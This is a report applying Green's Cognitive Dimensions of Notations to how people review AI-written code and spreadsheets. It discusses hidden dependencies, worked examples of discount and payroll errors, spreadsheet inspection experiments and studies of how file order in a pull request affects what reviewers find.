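# Cognitive Dimensions of Notations and Human Review of AI-Written Code, Proofs and Plans

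## What the cognitive dimensions are and how they apply to review

The Cognitive Dimensions of Notations is a vocabulary for describing how the form of a program, diagram or document makes mental work easier or harder. Thomas Green, a psychologist at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, began it in 1989, and designers of programming languages and editing tools adopted it to discuss usability. Its terms name things most people have encountered but have no word for, such as a link between two parts of a document that nobody notices until changing one breaks the other.

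AI systems now write much of the code, and some of the proofs and plans, that people used to write themselves. A human reviewer then reads the result and decides whether it is acceptable. Reviewers see the work only as marks on a screen, and the arrangement of those marks plausibly affects which errors they notice. Green's cognitive dimensions include terms for describing this effect, but he developed them mainly for people who write and change things, so they need some adapting for reviewers.

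### Notation, environment and medium

*Cognitive Dimensions of Notations* (Green, 1989) described a system that took dictation in the programming language Pascal, for people who had difficulty typing. The speech recogniser worked reasonably well, but the system failed because the speaker had to keep the program grammatically correct at every moment and, preferably, work from the first line to the last. Programmers usually start in the middle, jump about and go back. The problem came from combining Pascal with dictation, since Pascal caused no such trouble on paper and the recogniser coped well enough when someone read code out to it.

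This led Green to the slogan "System = Notation + Environment". The notation is the marks or symbols people write in, such as a programming language, a flowchart or a checklist. The environment is the tools they use to read or change it, such as an editor or a review screen. *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998), a tutorial for designers, added the medium, which may persist, like paper, or vanish, like speech. A cognitive dimension is a named property of this combination that affects mental work.

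The distinction matters for review because people reading the same notation in different tools can differ in what they can see, compare and try out. Suppose an AI has changed a block of code. One reviewer might read it on a web page that shows the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code, while another reads it in an editor that can jump to the definition of any name.

Green described five dimensions in 1989. The list had grown to 13 by 1996, when he and Marian Petre published an analysis of visual programming languages (in which the programmer joins boxes with wires). Two years later, Green and Blackwell wrote of "13 or so" dimensions, listed 14, and warned that the list might be neither complete nor fixed.

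### The dimensions from a reader's side

A hidden dependency is a link between two parts that a reader cannot see from one or both of them. Green's standard example is the spreadsheet. If cell C uses cell B, and B uses A, the formula in C refers to B but not to A, and nothing in A shows that other cells rely on it. Tracing C back to A is fairly easy because each formula shows which cell to check next. Tracing forward from A is much harder because the only sure method is to inspect every formula in the sheet.

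Visibility is how easily a reader can bring a needed part into view. Green and Blackwell found that checking the stored call-back number on one ordinary fax machine could take a dozen or more button presses, which is enough to put many people off checking. Juxtaposability is whether a reader can see two parts side by side. LabVIEW, a visual language for engineers, drew the two branches of a conditional on top of each other, so a reader could see what the program did when the condition held or when it failed, but never both at once.

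Role-expressiveness is how easily a reader can tell what a part is for. Flowcharts are poor at this because a loop and a simple choice consist of the same boxes and arrows, so the reader has to trace the arrows to tell them apart. In an early experiment that Green recounts, he and David Gilmore gave each functional chunk of a Pascal program its own colour, and readers spotted bugs in the program's plan more easily.

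Secondary notation is layout, colour, naming and comments that carry meaning outside the formal rules. Green and Blackwell illustrate it with a short program for the flight of a rocket. Three lines compute the vertical motion, and the three lines below them compute the horizontal motion in the same order. This layout lets a reader check that the two groups differ only where they should, for instance in the term for gravity. Interleaving the groups would make them harder to compare, even though the program would still compute the same answers.

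The other dimensions that concern a reader need less explanation:

- Closeness of mapping is how closely the notation resembles what it describes. LabVIEW programs look like circuit diagrams, which suits electronics engineers.
- Hard mental operations are steps that readers must work out in the head because the notation does not show them, as with a condition that contains several negatives.
- Diffuseness is how much text or space the notation needs to say something. COBOL, an old business language, has "MULTIPLY A BY B GIVING C" where others have a line of symbols.
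- Error-proneness is how far a notation invites mistakes by the person writing in it. Fortran programmers regularly confused the names I and O with the digits one and zero.
- Progressive evaluation is whether someone can check unfinished work along the way. A spreadsheet recalculates after every entry, so a wrong formula may show up at once as a strange number.

Several other dimensions matter mainly to writers. Viscosity is the amount of work a small change takes, as when adding one figure forces an author to renumber all the later ones. Premature commitment means having to decide before the necessary information is available, as when an amateur signwriter starts painting without knowing how much space the words need and runs out of board. Abstraction covers ways of treating many things as one, such as a heading style in a word processor. Provisionality is the freedom to make tentative marks,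 and consistency means that similar things look similar.

### Activities and trade-offs

Whether a dimension is good or bad depends on what the person is trying to do. Green and Blackwell distinguish four activities. Incrementation adds something without altering the structure, such as a new card in a card file. Transcription copies content from one form into another. Modification changes what is already there. In exploratory design, a person adds and changes things without knowing what the end product will be. Each activity has its own profile, the set of properties that suits it. Part of the tutorial's table of profiles follows.

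| | Transcription | Incrementation | Modification | Exploratory design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | acceptable | acceptable | harmful | harmful |
| Hidden dependencies | acceptable | acceptable | harmful | acceptable for small tasks |
| Visibility and juxtaposability | not vital | not vital | important | important |

Viscosity does little harm when someone is copying book details onto index cards, because they have no reason to restructure anything. Hidden dependencies are dangerous for someone revising another person's spreadsheet, who needs to know what each cell feeds. They are less dangerous for designers trying out ideas, who can remember for a while what depends on what, and one-way links spare them from updating connections every time they change their minds.

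A designer also can't improve every dimension at once. Green and Blackwell compare the dimensions to the temperature, pressure and volume of a fixed mass of gas, where setting any two determines the third. Similarly, a designer can usually change one dimension while holding a second steady, as long as some other dimension can change.

Green and Petre timed an experienced user making the same edit to a rocket program in three languages. The edit, which they had worked out beforehand, added a correction for air resistance. It took 63.3 seconds in Basic, a textual language, 193.6 in the visual language Prograph and 508.3 in LabVIEW, where the user had to shift boxes and rebuild wires. But LabVIEW's wires show where each value comes from, while in Basic the line that sets a value may be pages away from the line that uses it. LabVIEW removes this hidden dependency, but its programs are more viscous,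 meaning harder to change, and take up more screen space. The trial was too small for the exact ratio to mean much, though the direction of the difference is believable.

Some of these trade-offs affect readers. A spreadsheet tool can highlight every cell that feeds a chosen one, which exposes a hidden dependency but makes it hard to compare the dependencies of two cells. Comments help people understand code, but they go out of date when the code changes, and Green and Blackwell could hardly imagine a tool that would keep them accurate. Blackwell (2000), in *Dealing with New Cognitive Dimensions*, proposed "useful awkwardness" as a further dimension, because an interface that slows people down can make them think about the task. Slowing down a reviewer who approves changes with one click might have the same effect.

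### Review is not on the list

Checking somebody else's finished work is not one of the four activities. The tutorial mentions checking only in passing, where Green and Blackwell remark that transcription and incrementation need visibility and juxtaposability solely for "error-checking". That checking is done by the person who has just done the writing.

The list of activities later grew. Blackwell noted in December 2000 that a questionnaire based on the dimensions already included searching, while the tutorial still lacked it. *Notational Systems* (Blackwell and Green, 2002) gave six activities, adding both searching, defined as hunting for a known target, and exploratory understanding, defined as discovering how something works or how its author organised it. A reviewer does both, but often without a known target, because a reviewer does not know where the error is or whether there is one.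 Exploratory understanding is closer to review but does not include judging the work, so a person can understand exactly what a piece of code does and still fail to notice that nobody asked for it.

Blackwell and Green's method is also difficult to apply to review in practice. It has five steps: get to know the system, decide what the user will do with it, choose representative tasks, go through each task asking about the dimensions, and compare the resulting profile with the ideal one for that activity. For the ideal profiles, they refer the reader to the 1998 table, which has no column for either of the new activities or for review. The table also has no rows for role-expressiveness, closeness of mapping, hard mental operations or progressive evaluation, because the tutorial treats those only in outline. These are the dimensions a reviewer might be expected to rely on most.

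Error-proneness does not fill the gap, because it concerns making mistakes, whereas a reviewer's problem is overlooking mistakes that somebody or something else has made. For example, a language that makes programmers declare each name before using it is less error-prone because it prevents many typing errors, but it may not make a wrong formula any easier for a reader to spot. In his 1989 paper, Green mentioned low-level errors "in reading" as a possible further dimension, but he meant confusing one symbol with another, and a reviewer can read every symbol correctly and still accept a wrong program.

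So the profile for review has to be inferred. Hidden dependencies are probably harmful for much the same reason as in modification, because the reviewer has to judge consequences outside the changed lines. Visibility and juxtaposability are probably important too. Viscosity should matter less to a reviewer than to an author, particularly when the reviewer can send the work back and an AI will redo it in a minute.

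The table below turns the ten relevant dimensions into questions. The questions are this report's application of the published definitions. Neither Green nor Blackwell wrote them, and nobody has validated them as a checklist.

| Dimension | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Hidden dependencies | What does this part rely on, and what relies on it, that is not on the screen? |
| Visibility | How many steps does it take to reach the definition, requirement or test that would settle a doubt? |
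| Juxtaposability | Can the old version and the new one, or the request and the result, sit side by side? |
| Closeness of mapping | Could someone who knows the subject, but not the notation, tell whether this is right? |
| Role-expressiveness | Is it clear what each part is for, before working out how it operates? |
| Hard mental operations | What must the reviewer calculate, negate or remember to reach a verdict? |
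| Diffuseness | How much is there to read, and does the important part stand out from the rest? |
| Error-proneness | Which mistakes does this notation make easy, so that the reviewer should look for them first? |
| Secondary notation | Do the names, comments and layout agree with what the formal text does? |
| Progressive evaluation | Can the reviewer try out one piece without waiting for the whole? |

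The question about error-proneness differs most from its source, because it turns a warning to authors into advice to reviewers on where to look. It also assumes that an AI will make the same mistakes in a notation that people tend to make, which is doubtful in some cases. For example, Fortran programmers mixed up O and zero because the two look alike, but an AI may not confuse them for that reason.

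### One wrong discount

A small invented example shows what the questions pick out. An AI has changed one line in a shop's billing code, and the reviewer sees this:

`total = price * (1 - DISCOUNT)`

The line gives the right price if DISCOUNT is a fraction. With 0.15, an item priced at 100 comes to 100 × (1 − 0.15) = 85. But a settings file elsewhere contains `DISCOUNT = 15`, because whoever wrote it meant 15 per cent, so the program computes a price of 100 × (1 − 15) = −1400. Each line is reasonable by itself, but they assume different units, and no screen shows both.

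One remedy is to display the settings line next to the changed line, which alters the environment but not the code. This improves juxtaposability and exposes the hidden dependency. The reviewer still has to notice that 15 makes no sense after "1 −", and somebody skimming may miss this. The view also takes up space, and a real change may involve dozens of such names, so the tool or the reviewer must choose which definitions to show. An editor that opens the definition on request avoids the clutter but requires a click, which a hurried reviewer may not think worth making. Blackwell has modelled such choices as investments of attention.

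A clearer name, such as `DISCOUNT_PERCENT`, would make the changed line `price * (1 - DISCOUNT_PERCENT)`. A reviewer who knows that a percentage must be divided by 100 can then see the mistake without opening another file. Renaming the constant changes the secondary notation, which makes the code more role-expressive. It also makes the line longer, a small drawback in diffuseness. The larger drawback is that the computer does not check what names mean. If the author had named the constant `DISCOUNT_FRACTION` and still set it to 15, the reviewer would have had more reason to believe, wrongly, that the value was a fraction.

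The third remedy is to run the line on a price of 100 and show the result, −1400. This is progressive evaluation, and it also spares the reviewer a hard mental operation because the machine does the arithmetic. It is probably the most reliable of the three remedies for this error, since hardly anyone would accept a negative price. But a run on a price of 0 would miss the error, because the total is 0 whether the discount is 0.15 or 15. And if the settings file said 0.25 when the shop meant to offer 15 per cent, a price of 100 would give 75, which is plausible. A reviewer would have to know what the shop intended to catch that mistake, and none of the three remedies provides that information.

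It also matters which side of the dependency the AI changes. Suppose the billing line had been there for years, with the constant at 0.15, and the AI changed the constant in the settings file to 15. The reviewer would see one changed number and no sign of the code it breaks. This is Green's harder case, in which the reader starts from cell A and has to find everything that depends on it. The error is the same in both versions, but in the first the reviewer can at least look up the name DISCOUNT.

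### Are the dimensions too vague to test?

Moody (2009), in *Theory development in visual language research*, assessed the framework against established accounts of what makes a scientific theory. He granted that it had become the predominant paradigm for analysing visual languages, but concluded that it was not scientific by the standards researchers normally apply. In the same year he published "The 'Physics' of Notations", which sought a more scientific basis for designing visual notations in software engineering. Moody (2010), in *The "physics" of notations*, wrote that designers typically offer no rationale, scientific or otherwise, for their graphical choices.

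Green and Blackwell, who developed the framework, conceded in 1998 that their broad-brush approach "pays by being too unspecific", which made it hard to measure the dimensions or even to say exactly what they meant. Their own tutorial rates secondary notation for exploratory design in three different ways. The text calls it highly relevant, the table beside it marks it "harmful ?", and the summary table has "v. harmful". This looseness is a serious problem for anyone hoping to predict what reviewers will miss. If reviewers overlook an error in terse code, one can blame hard mental operations, but one can also blame diffuseness if they overlook it in a wordier version, so the dimensions don't predict either result.

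Some researchers have tried to make the definitions more precise. Green and David Benyon modelled the structure of musical scores so that they could calculate how much work a change takes. To move a piece into another key, a copyist must rewrite every note, so the work grows in proportion to the number of notes. In the notation called tonic sol-fa, the same change takes a single action. Yang and colleagues defined 18 benchmarks for visual languages in 1997. One is the fraction of the system's sources of dependencies that the display shows explicitly. Another is the number of steps needed, in the worst case, to reach information about a dependency. In the discount example, a side-by-side view would raise the first figure from 0 to 1 for that one constant and cut the second to zero, but neither figure measures whether the reviewer will notice the 15.

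One answer to Moody can be drawn from a chapter Blackwell and Green wrote in 2002, seven years before his paper. They describe the framework as a set of "discussion tools", not an analytic method, meant to give people shared names for things they half know already. They illustrate this with a real newsgroup exchange in which a user of a document editor complains at length about having to repeat every formatting change by hand, and the people answering struggle to grasp the point. Their rewritten version is shorter and reaches the trade-off sooner. The user says that the program is too viscous for modification, and someone warns that a tree of styles would bring hidden dependencies.

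This is a fair defence of a vocabulary, since a word like "viscous" is neither true nor false. It is less successful as a defence of everything that Blackwell and Green claim, because in the same chapter they describe the framework as "deriving usability predictions" from the structure of a notation, while admitting that its breadth "precludes detailed predictions". The sensible course is to use the dimensions as a vocabulary and test the particular claims that people make with them. For example, "hidden dependencies are bad for reviewers" is too vague to disprove, but an experiment could test whether reviewers accept fewer errors of units when they see a constant's definition beside its use.

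The natural measure for such an experiment is the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of incorrect outputs that reviewers judge correct. If reviewers examine 40 faulty changes and pass 10, the rate is 25 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, when most outputs are correct, a reviewer can score well by approving everything. But a reviewer who rejects everything has a wrong-acceptance rate of zero, so the experiment also needs to measure the share of correct outputs that reviewers rejected. Speed and confidence are worth recording, but neither shows whether reviewers caught the errors.

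Researchers have seldom used the dimensions in this way. *A Systematic Literature Review of Cognitive Dimensions* (Hadhrawi, Blackwell and Church, 2017) analysed 1,638 of the publications that cite the framework's main papers. The largest group, 585, used the dimensions to discuss the design of a notation or system, as Green had wanted, although 208 of these concentrated on a single dimension. Another 211 used them to evaluate a finished design, and 521 cited the framework without engaging with it. A few cited it to support the view that pictures are inherently better than text, or the reverse, although its central message is that no notation is best for every task. Among the dimensions whose names were distinctive enough for their uses to be counted, viscosity, a writer's problem, appeared in the most publications.

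Of the 211 evaluations, 22 were only plans for future work, and five were mentioned without any description of what they involved or found. Hadhrawi and colleagues singled out two as more "objective" than the rest. One scored a system by the number of dimensions it satisfied, which is odd because the dimensions are neither good nor bad in themselves. The other used the dimensions to design an experiment.

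## Spreadsheets and visual programs: experiments on notation and errors

Spreadsheets and visual programming languages are a good first test of the dimensions. Green drew examples from both and ran experiments on visual languages. Researchers have also asked people to find errors in spreadsheets since the early 1990s, so a fair amount is known about what readers miss.

### One wrong reference in five cells

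Green and Blackwell call the links in a spreadsheet formula one-way, because the cells a formula uses do not point back to it, and local, because the formula shows only the cells it refers to directly. Web links are also one-way, because the owner of a page can see where its links lead but not which other pages link to it.

The effort needed to expose a typical dependency, called its search cost, depends on how long the trail is, how much it branches and how hard each link is to follow. Suppose every formula refers to three other cells, and the trail runs back four steps before it ends in typed numbers. Checking everything behind one total then means visiting 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 cells, and a fifth step would add 243 more. With two references per formula, four steps would take only 30 visits. Real spreadsheets usually require fewer visits, because several formulas often refer to the same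 cell. Green and Blackwell suspected that hidden dependencies cause many spreadsheet errors, possibly because people hope for the best instead of tracing every consequence of a change.

Here is an invented payroll sheet with one wrong reference:

| Cell | Label | Content | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Hours worked | 40 | 40 |
| B2 | Hourly rate | 20 | 20 |
| B3 | Gross pay | =B1*B2 | 800 |
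| B4 | Pension, 6% | =B3*0.06 | 48 |
| B5 | Net pay | =B3-B1 | 760 |

The author meant to write =B3-B4, which gives 752, but clicked on the hours instead of the pension. The result is wrong by only 8 and looks reasonable. A reader who traces backwards from B5 will visit B3, B1 and B2 but never reach the pension in B4. No formula uses B4, which is a sign of the error, but nothing in the cell shows this. Anyone can check five cells, but checking a workbook of ordinary size is much harder. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites a census of two organisations whose spreadsheets averaged over 4,000 formulas.

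A tool that draws an arrow from each cell to the cells that use it would show no arrow leaving B4. Applied to someone checking a finished sheet, the definitions therefore suggest that readers will have particular trouble with wrong references and that displaying the links will help. Green and Blackwell did not make these predictions about reviewers. The example also suggests two reasons to doubt the predictions. A reader who sees only the values can catch this error by subtracting 48 from 800. And if the pension rate should have been 5 per cent, the answer would be wrong even with every arrow in the right place.

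### How many errors people find

Panko reports that people found 60 per cent of the errors on average across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the earliest well-known experiment, published by Dennis Galletta and colleagues in 1993, participants found 56 per cent. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, notes that accountants did slightly better than business students in that experiment, while experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

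In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from hurrying. Working alone, the students found 63 per cent of the errors. They then met in groups of three and pooled their findings, which raised the share to 83 per cent. No group found a new error in the meeting, and one left out an error that a member had found earlier.

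If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the three readers had missed them independently, pooling their results would have caught about 95 per cent of the errors (1 − 0.37³) rather than 83 per cent. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, so adding reviewers who read the same display helps less than it would if their misses were independent.

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made while building them from a written description of a company. Another 44 students inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it had any errors, and together found 56 per cent of the errors. They found 69 per cent of execution errors, where the builder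 had the right plan but typed or clicked wrongly, and 48 per cent of planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. Planning errors made up 84 per cent of the total. The wrong reference in the payroll sheet is an execution error, which is the rarer type and the easier one to find.

The same paper gives detection rates by type of error from a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson. He asked 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, to inspect a sheet with 15 planted errors in a simulated version of Excel. They found 37 per cent. Some of the errors concern which cells a formula uses, and others concern what the formula does with them:

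| Error in Anderson's spreadsheet | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula uses an incomplete range | 52% |
| Sum counts additional cells | 57% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Author typed 25 instead of C25 | 55% |
| Operations happen in the wrong order | 57% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |

The first three rows are errors of reference, and people found them about as often as the next three, which a reader can see within a single formula. So there is no sign here that wrong references are especially hard to spot. This is only weak evidence against the framework, because a reader can often notice a wrong reference by looking at the formula and the labels beside it. Hidden dependencies should do most harm when an error shows up only after several steps, and Anderson's categories do not separate those cases. 85 per cent of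 people missed the number stored as text, which is a failure of visibility because the cell looks exactly like a number.

These experiments used small spreadsheets, but reviewers at work have far more to read. Aurigemma and Panko cite audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam that typically took 25 to 75 hours for a moderately sized spreadsheet. Most workplaces may therefore find less than the 60 per cent of errors found in a short exercise, unless they set aside that much time.

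### Do displays of dependencies help?

The simplest way to make a spreadsheet's links more visible is to show the formulas. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) gave 113 business students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Four groups saw it on paper or on screen, with or without formulas. A fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its value. The students found only about half of the errors, and those who could consult the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

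This result does not fit the expectation that visibility improves review. Perhaps people can recalculate suspicious numbers on a single page, as with the 800 and the 48, and so have little need for the formulas. A larger sheet might give a different result. The special printout did seem to reduce the number of correct cells that people marked as errors, a benefit that a count of errors found would not show. People who read on paper found more errors than people who read on screens, but they also took longer, so the extra time may have mattered more than the paper.

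Arrows between dependent cells have done better. In *Spreadsheet Visualization Effects on Error Correction*, Chan (2004) tested two tools, one that drew these arrows and one that added a display of each cell's role as input, process or output. People detected significantly more errors with the arrows than with a plain spreadsheet. Davis had earlier compared a flowchart-like diagram with arrows drawn on the sheet, and *Visual Checking of Spreadsheets* (2008) describes both as helpful for investigating dependencies and debugging. Chan's experiment is the most direct support for the framework here, because the arrows that helped people find errors show links that a plain sheet hides.

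A study of professional practice supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Powell, Baker and Lawson inspected 50 working spreadsheets with the help of software, then read through the remaining formulas. Aurigemma and Panko report that 43 per cent of the errors the team found came from maps of the spreadsheets' structure, and about 18 per cent from reading the formulas. But the team used the maps first, so errors that either method could have found were counted under the maps. The number of errors the team missed is also unknown, and it spent only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet on average. The figures show that maps are a quick way to find some errors, but not that a reader with a map finds a larger share of them.

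Software that marks suspicious cells offers a judgement instead of showing the spreadsheet's structure. Aurigemma and Panko tested two such programs on their 97 natural errors. Five students, who already knew where the errors were, decided whether each program had flagged them usefully. They recorded only five useful flags in 970 opportunities, all from one student. Aurigemma and Panko compare this 0.5 per cent with the 56 per cent of errors that human inspectors found. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the 970 counts each error ten times, but the five flags still cover at most five of the 97 errors. The programs could also draw maps, but Aurigemma and Panko did not test that feature.

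Many tools are never tested this way. *Breviz* (2011) presents a program that turns spreadsheets into diagrams of how data flows between worksheets. The paper lists patterns that might indicate mistakes, such as data going back and forth between two sheets, but leaves it to later research to test whether they do.

### Matching the notation to the question

Why would arrows help when formulas did not? Part of the answer may lie in the match-mismatch hypothesis, which holds that a notation helps when its structure fits the question someone is asking. Consider two ways of writing the same rules for a walk:

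```
if raining:
    if cold: stay in
    else: take umbrella
else: go without
```

```
stay in:        if raining and cold
take umbrella:  if raining and not cold
go without:     if not raining
```

The first version suits a forward question, such as what happens when it is raining and warm, because the reader can follow the conditions down to the action. The second suits a backward question, such as what the weather was if someone took an umbrella. To answer that from the first version, the reader has to find the action and work back up through the conditions, turning an "else" into "not cold". This is hard to do mentally, and the second version makes it unnecessary.

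David Gilmore and Green tested the idea in 1984, in *Comprehension and Recall of Miniature Programs*. They gave non-programmers small programs in both kinds of notation and asked them both kinds of question, first with the program in view and then from memory. People tended to do better when the notation matched the question. The notation also affected their answers from memory, which suggests that readers do not convert everything they understand into one neutral mental form.

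A spreadsheet formula matches the question "what does this cell use?" but not "what uses this cell?", while arrows between cells show the answers to both. In *The Role of Visualization Tools in Spreadsheet Error Correction*, Goswami, Chan and Kim applied a similar theory to a tool for following chains of cells and concluded that performance depends on the fit between tool and task. But many errors require a reviewer to ask a question that neither formulas nor arrows match, such as whether the company should be deducting a pension at all.

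In 1991, Green, Petre and Rachel Bellamy tested the hypothesis against the stronger claim that pictures are simply better than text. They wrote small conditional programs in two textual forms and two visual forms in LabVIEW. In each medium, one form suited forward questions (what a program would do with given inputs) and the other suited backward questions (which inputs would lead to a given result). Programmers then answered both kinds of question. The match between form and question made some difference, but readers were slower with the LabVIEW programs than with text for both kinds.

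LabVIEW programs took longer to read than text, even though their wires leave fewer dependencies hidden, which is hard to explain with a simple reading of the dimensions. But these programs consisted mostly of conditions, and wires don't help much with those. Readers had to trace lines and logic symbols to work out which conditions applied, which is again a hard mental operation. Petre later argued that reading graphics well is a skill people must learn. Wires may still help readers find where a number came from.

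### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Green, Petre and Bellamy mainly measured how quickly people answered questions about working programs. Speed is a reasonable measure of comprehension, but slower readers may catch more errors, as people reading on paper did in Galletta's experiment. So the finding that people answered faster when reading text doesn't show that reviewers of text miss fewer errors.

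Panko reports that people writing spreadsheets in 14 laboratory studies, with 967 participants in total, got an average of 3.9 per cent of cells wrong. Even a low rate matters because errors accumulate. If 25 cells feed a total and each has a 3.9 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63 per cent. New tools often aim to reduce these errors. *Kale* (2026), for instance, describes an experiment that compares how correctly and quickly people build spreadsheets in a new system and in a traditional one. Participants could not use generative AI, because the researchers wanted to watch them write formulas.

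The third measure, errors found while reading, is the one that matters for review, and it can stay the same when the others improve. If formulas are written with an error rate of 3.9 per cent and a reader finds 60 per cent of the errors, a sheet of 100 formulas will still contain about 1.6 errors on average. Halving the writing errors would cut this to 0.8, and so would raising the reader's share from 60 to 80 per cent. When an AI writes the formulas, a notation that prevents slips by human authors may not reduce the writing errors, and the reviewer then has to find a larger share of them.

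The inspection experiments and Chan's study of arrows measure the percentage of errors found, whereas a wrong-acceptance rate measures the percentage of faulty outputs accepted. Someone who finds only five of eight planted errors would presumably still send the spreadsheet back. If a spreadsheet has one error and a reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the reviewer will accept the faulty sheet 40 per cent of the time. With two such errors, and independent chances of finding them, this falls to 16 per cent. So as AI systems make fewer mistakes, a reviewer with unchanged skill could accept a larger share of the faulty spreadsheets, although there would be fewer faulty spreadsheets overall.

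### Checking spreadsheets that an AI wrote

AI may also change which errors there are to find. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of publicised spreadsheet disasters, expects it to reduce small slips such as mistyped syntax but create systematic errors that recur. Reviewers who look for the one formula in a column that differs from its neighbours would then catch fewer errors, because if an AI puts the same wrong formula in every row, none of them differs.

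People do not seem to check such formulas much unless something prompts them to. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an AI assistant that guides people through building a spreadsheet, participants did very little testing or debugging with either the assistant or the baseline. Independent evaluators then found formula errors in the results from both. Appearance can also distract people. In pilot sessions for *TEN* (2025), a system that extracts tables with AI, people evaluating and fixing the tables often concentrated on fonts, spacing and the number of formulas.

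Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested a display that comes close to the recommendations based on the dimensions. Their Excel add-in, PISTA, pauses an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions by itself) after each significant step. It then explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. An earlier trial with eight people showed the trade-off between exposing dependencies and keeping the display readable. Highlighting every affected cell overwhelmed participants, and four complained that the logic remained hidden behind the values.

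Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and summarised them. An expert had judged that each task could be done in 15 minutes. With PISTA, people explained more fully what the agent had done and said they could identify its changes more easily. The number of issues detected per session was 2.12 with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but Sabouri and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, and the count includes issues that the tool itself detected. The finished spreadsheets met 53 per cent of the requirements with PISTA and 50 per cent without it.

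The results are too limited to support Sabouri and colleagues' conclusion that people need to take part in the agent's decisions as it works, and that better review afterwards will not be enough. The researchers did not plant known errors, so we don't know what share of the mistakes participants caught in either version, and only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas. The clearest gains were in participants' understanding and how they felt about the tool, which don't guarantee that they will find more errors. One participant who trusted PISTA more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work.

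## Code changes: order, size and context in review

Programmers usually submit changes for review rather than whole programs. In most teams, the author uploads a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the shared code. Reviewers read the edits, comment beside particular lines, and approve the change or ask for another version. They usually see a diff, which lists the removed and added lines in each file, with a few unchanged lines around each edit. Gullstrand Heander (2025), in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review*, notes that the first dedicated review tool had a two-way diff in 1990 and that today's popular tools still centre on it.

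Here is a simplified diff, adapted from a change that researchers used in an experiment:

```
Table.java
-   void columnMoved(Event e) { }
+   void columnMoved(Event e) {
+       model.columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
+   }

TableModel.java
+   void columnMoved(int from, int to) { ... }
```

A minus marks a removed line and a plus marks an added one. The change lets people drag a column to a new place in a table. The function in the second file expects the column's old position first and its new position second, but the call in the first file passes them in reverse order. As in the discount example, each line looks reasonable by itself, and a reader has to compare the call with the function to see the mistake.

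### What the dimensions predict about diffs

A diff puts the old and new versions of a line side by side, so its juxtaposability is excellent for that comparison. It shows much less about how the changed lines connect to the rest of the program. The predictions below apply the published definitions to diffs, which Green and Blackwell did not do.

Reviewers will probably have more trouble with errors that depend on unseen code than with errors they can see in the changed lines. As in spreadsheets, dependencies are hardest to trace from the part that others depend on. Suppose an author swaps the order of a function's arguments in its definition and forgets to update the calls. The diff shows the new definition, but the calls that are now wrong may be in files that don't appear in it. Forgotten edits like these are hard to spot because a diff marks only what the author changed.

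Long changes should also be harder to review, because there is more to read and there are more pairs of parts that might conflict. A change with 3 parts has 3 such pairs, one with 15 has 105, and one with 21 has 210. The parts in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

The dimensions are less informative about the order of files. Order should matter when it separates parts that a reader needs to compare. If the files are unrelated, the definitions give no reason to expect a bug in the fifth file to be harder to find than the same bug in the first.

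### The first file and the last

Review tools generally list files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow the list. In a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reported that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40 per cent of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and for test files. Later files might contain fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. The participants did not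 know beforehand that bugs had been planted.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Condition leaves out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. In that row, the chance of finding the bug fell by about 41 per cent. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 per cent lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64 per cent lower chance.

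Hidden dependencies can't explain this result, because the researchers kept links between the files to a minimum and made sure that the two faulty files had none. Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09, so they probably paid less attention towards the end. The dimensions do not predict this sizeable effect of presentation.

The bug in the first row raises another problem for the framework because it suggests that people may not compare two things even when they are side by side. According to a comment above the function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 would get a 10 per cent discount, but the condition a few lines below covered only levels above 2. The requirement and the code were already close together, which is the aim of juxtaposability, yet 54 of the 106 participants missed the discrepancy.

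It is less clear how much file order matters in ordinary projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests and counted 56.7 per cent of files in first position as buggy, against 61.5 per cent in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and bugs was only 0.022. Their measure is also crude. They counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to touch it included a bug fix to that file, and they identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the author's notes. More than half of all the files were buggy by this measure, so the data are weak evidence for or against the experiment's result.

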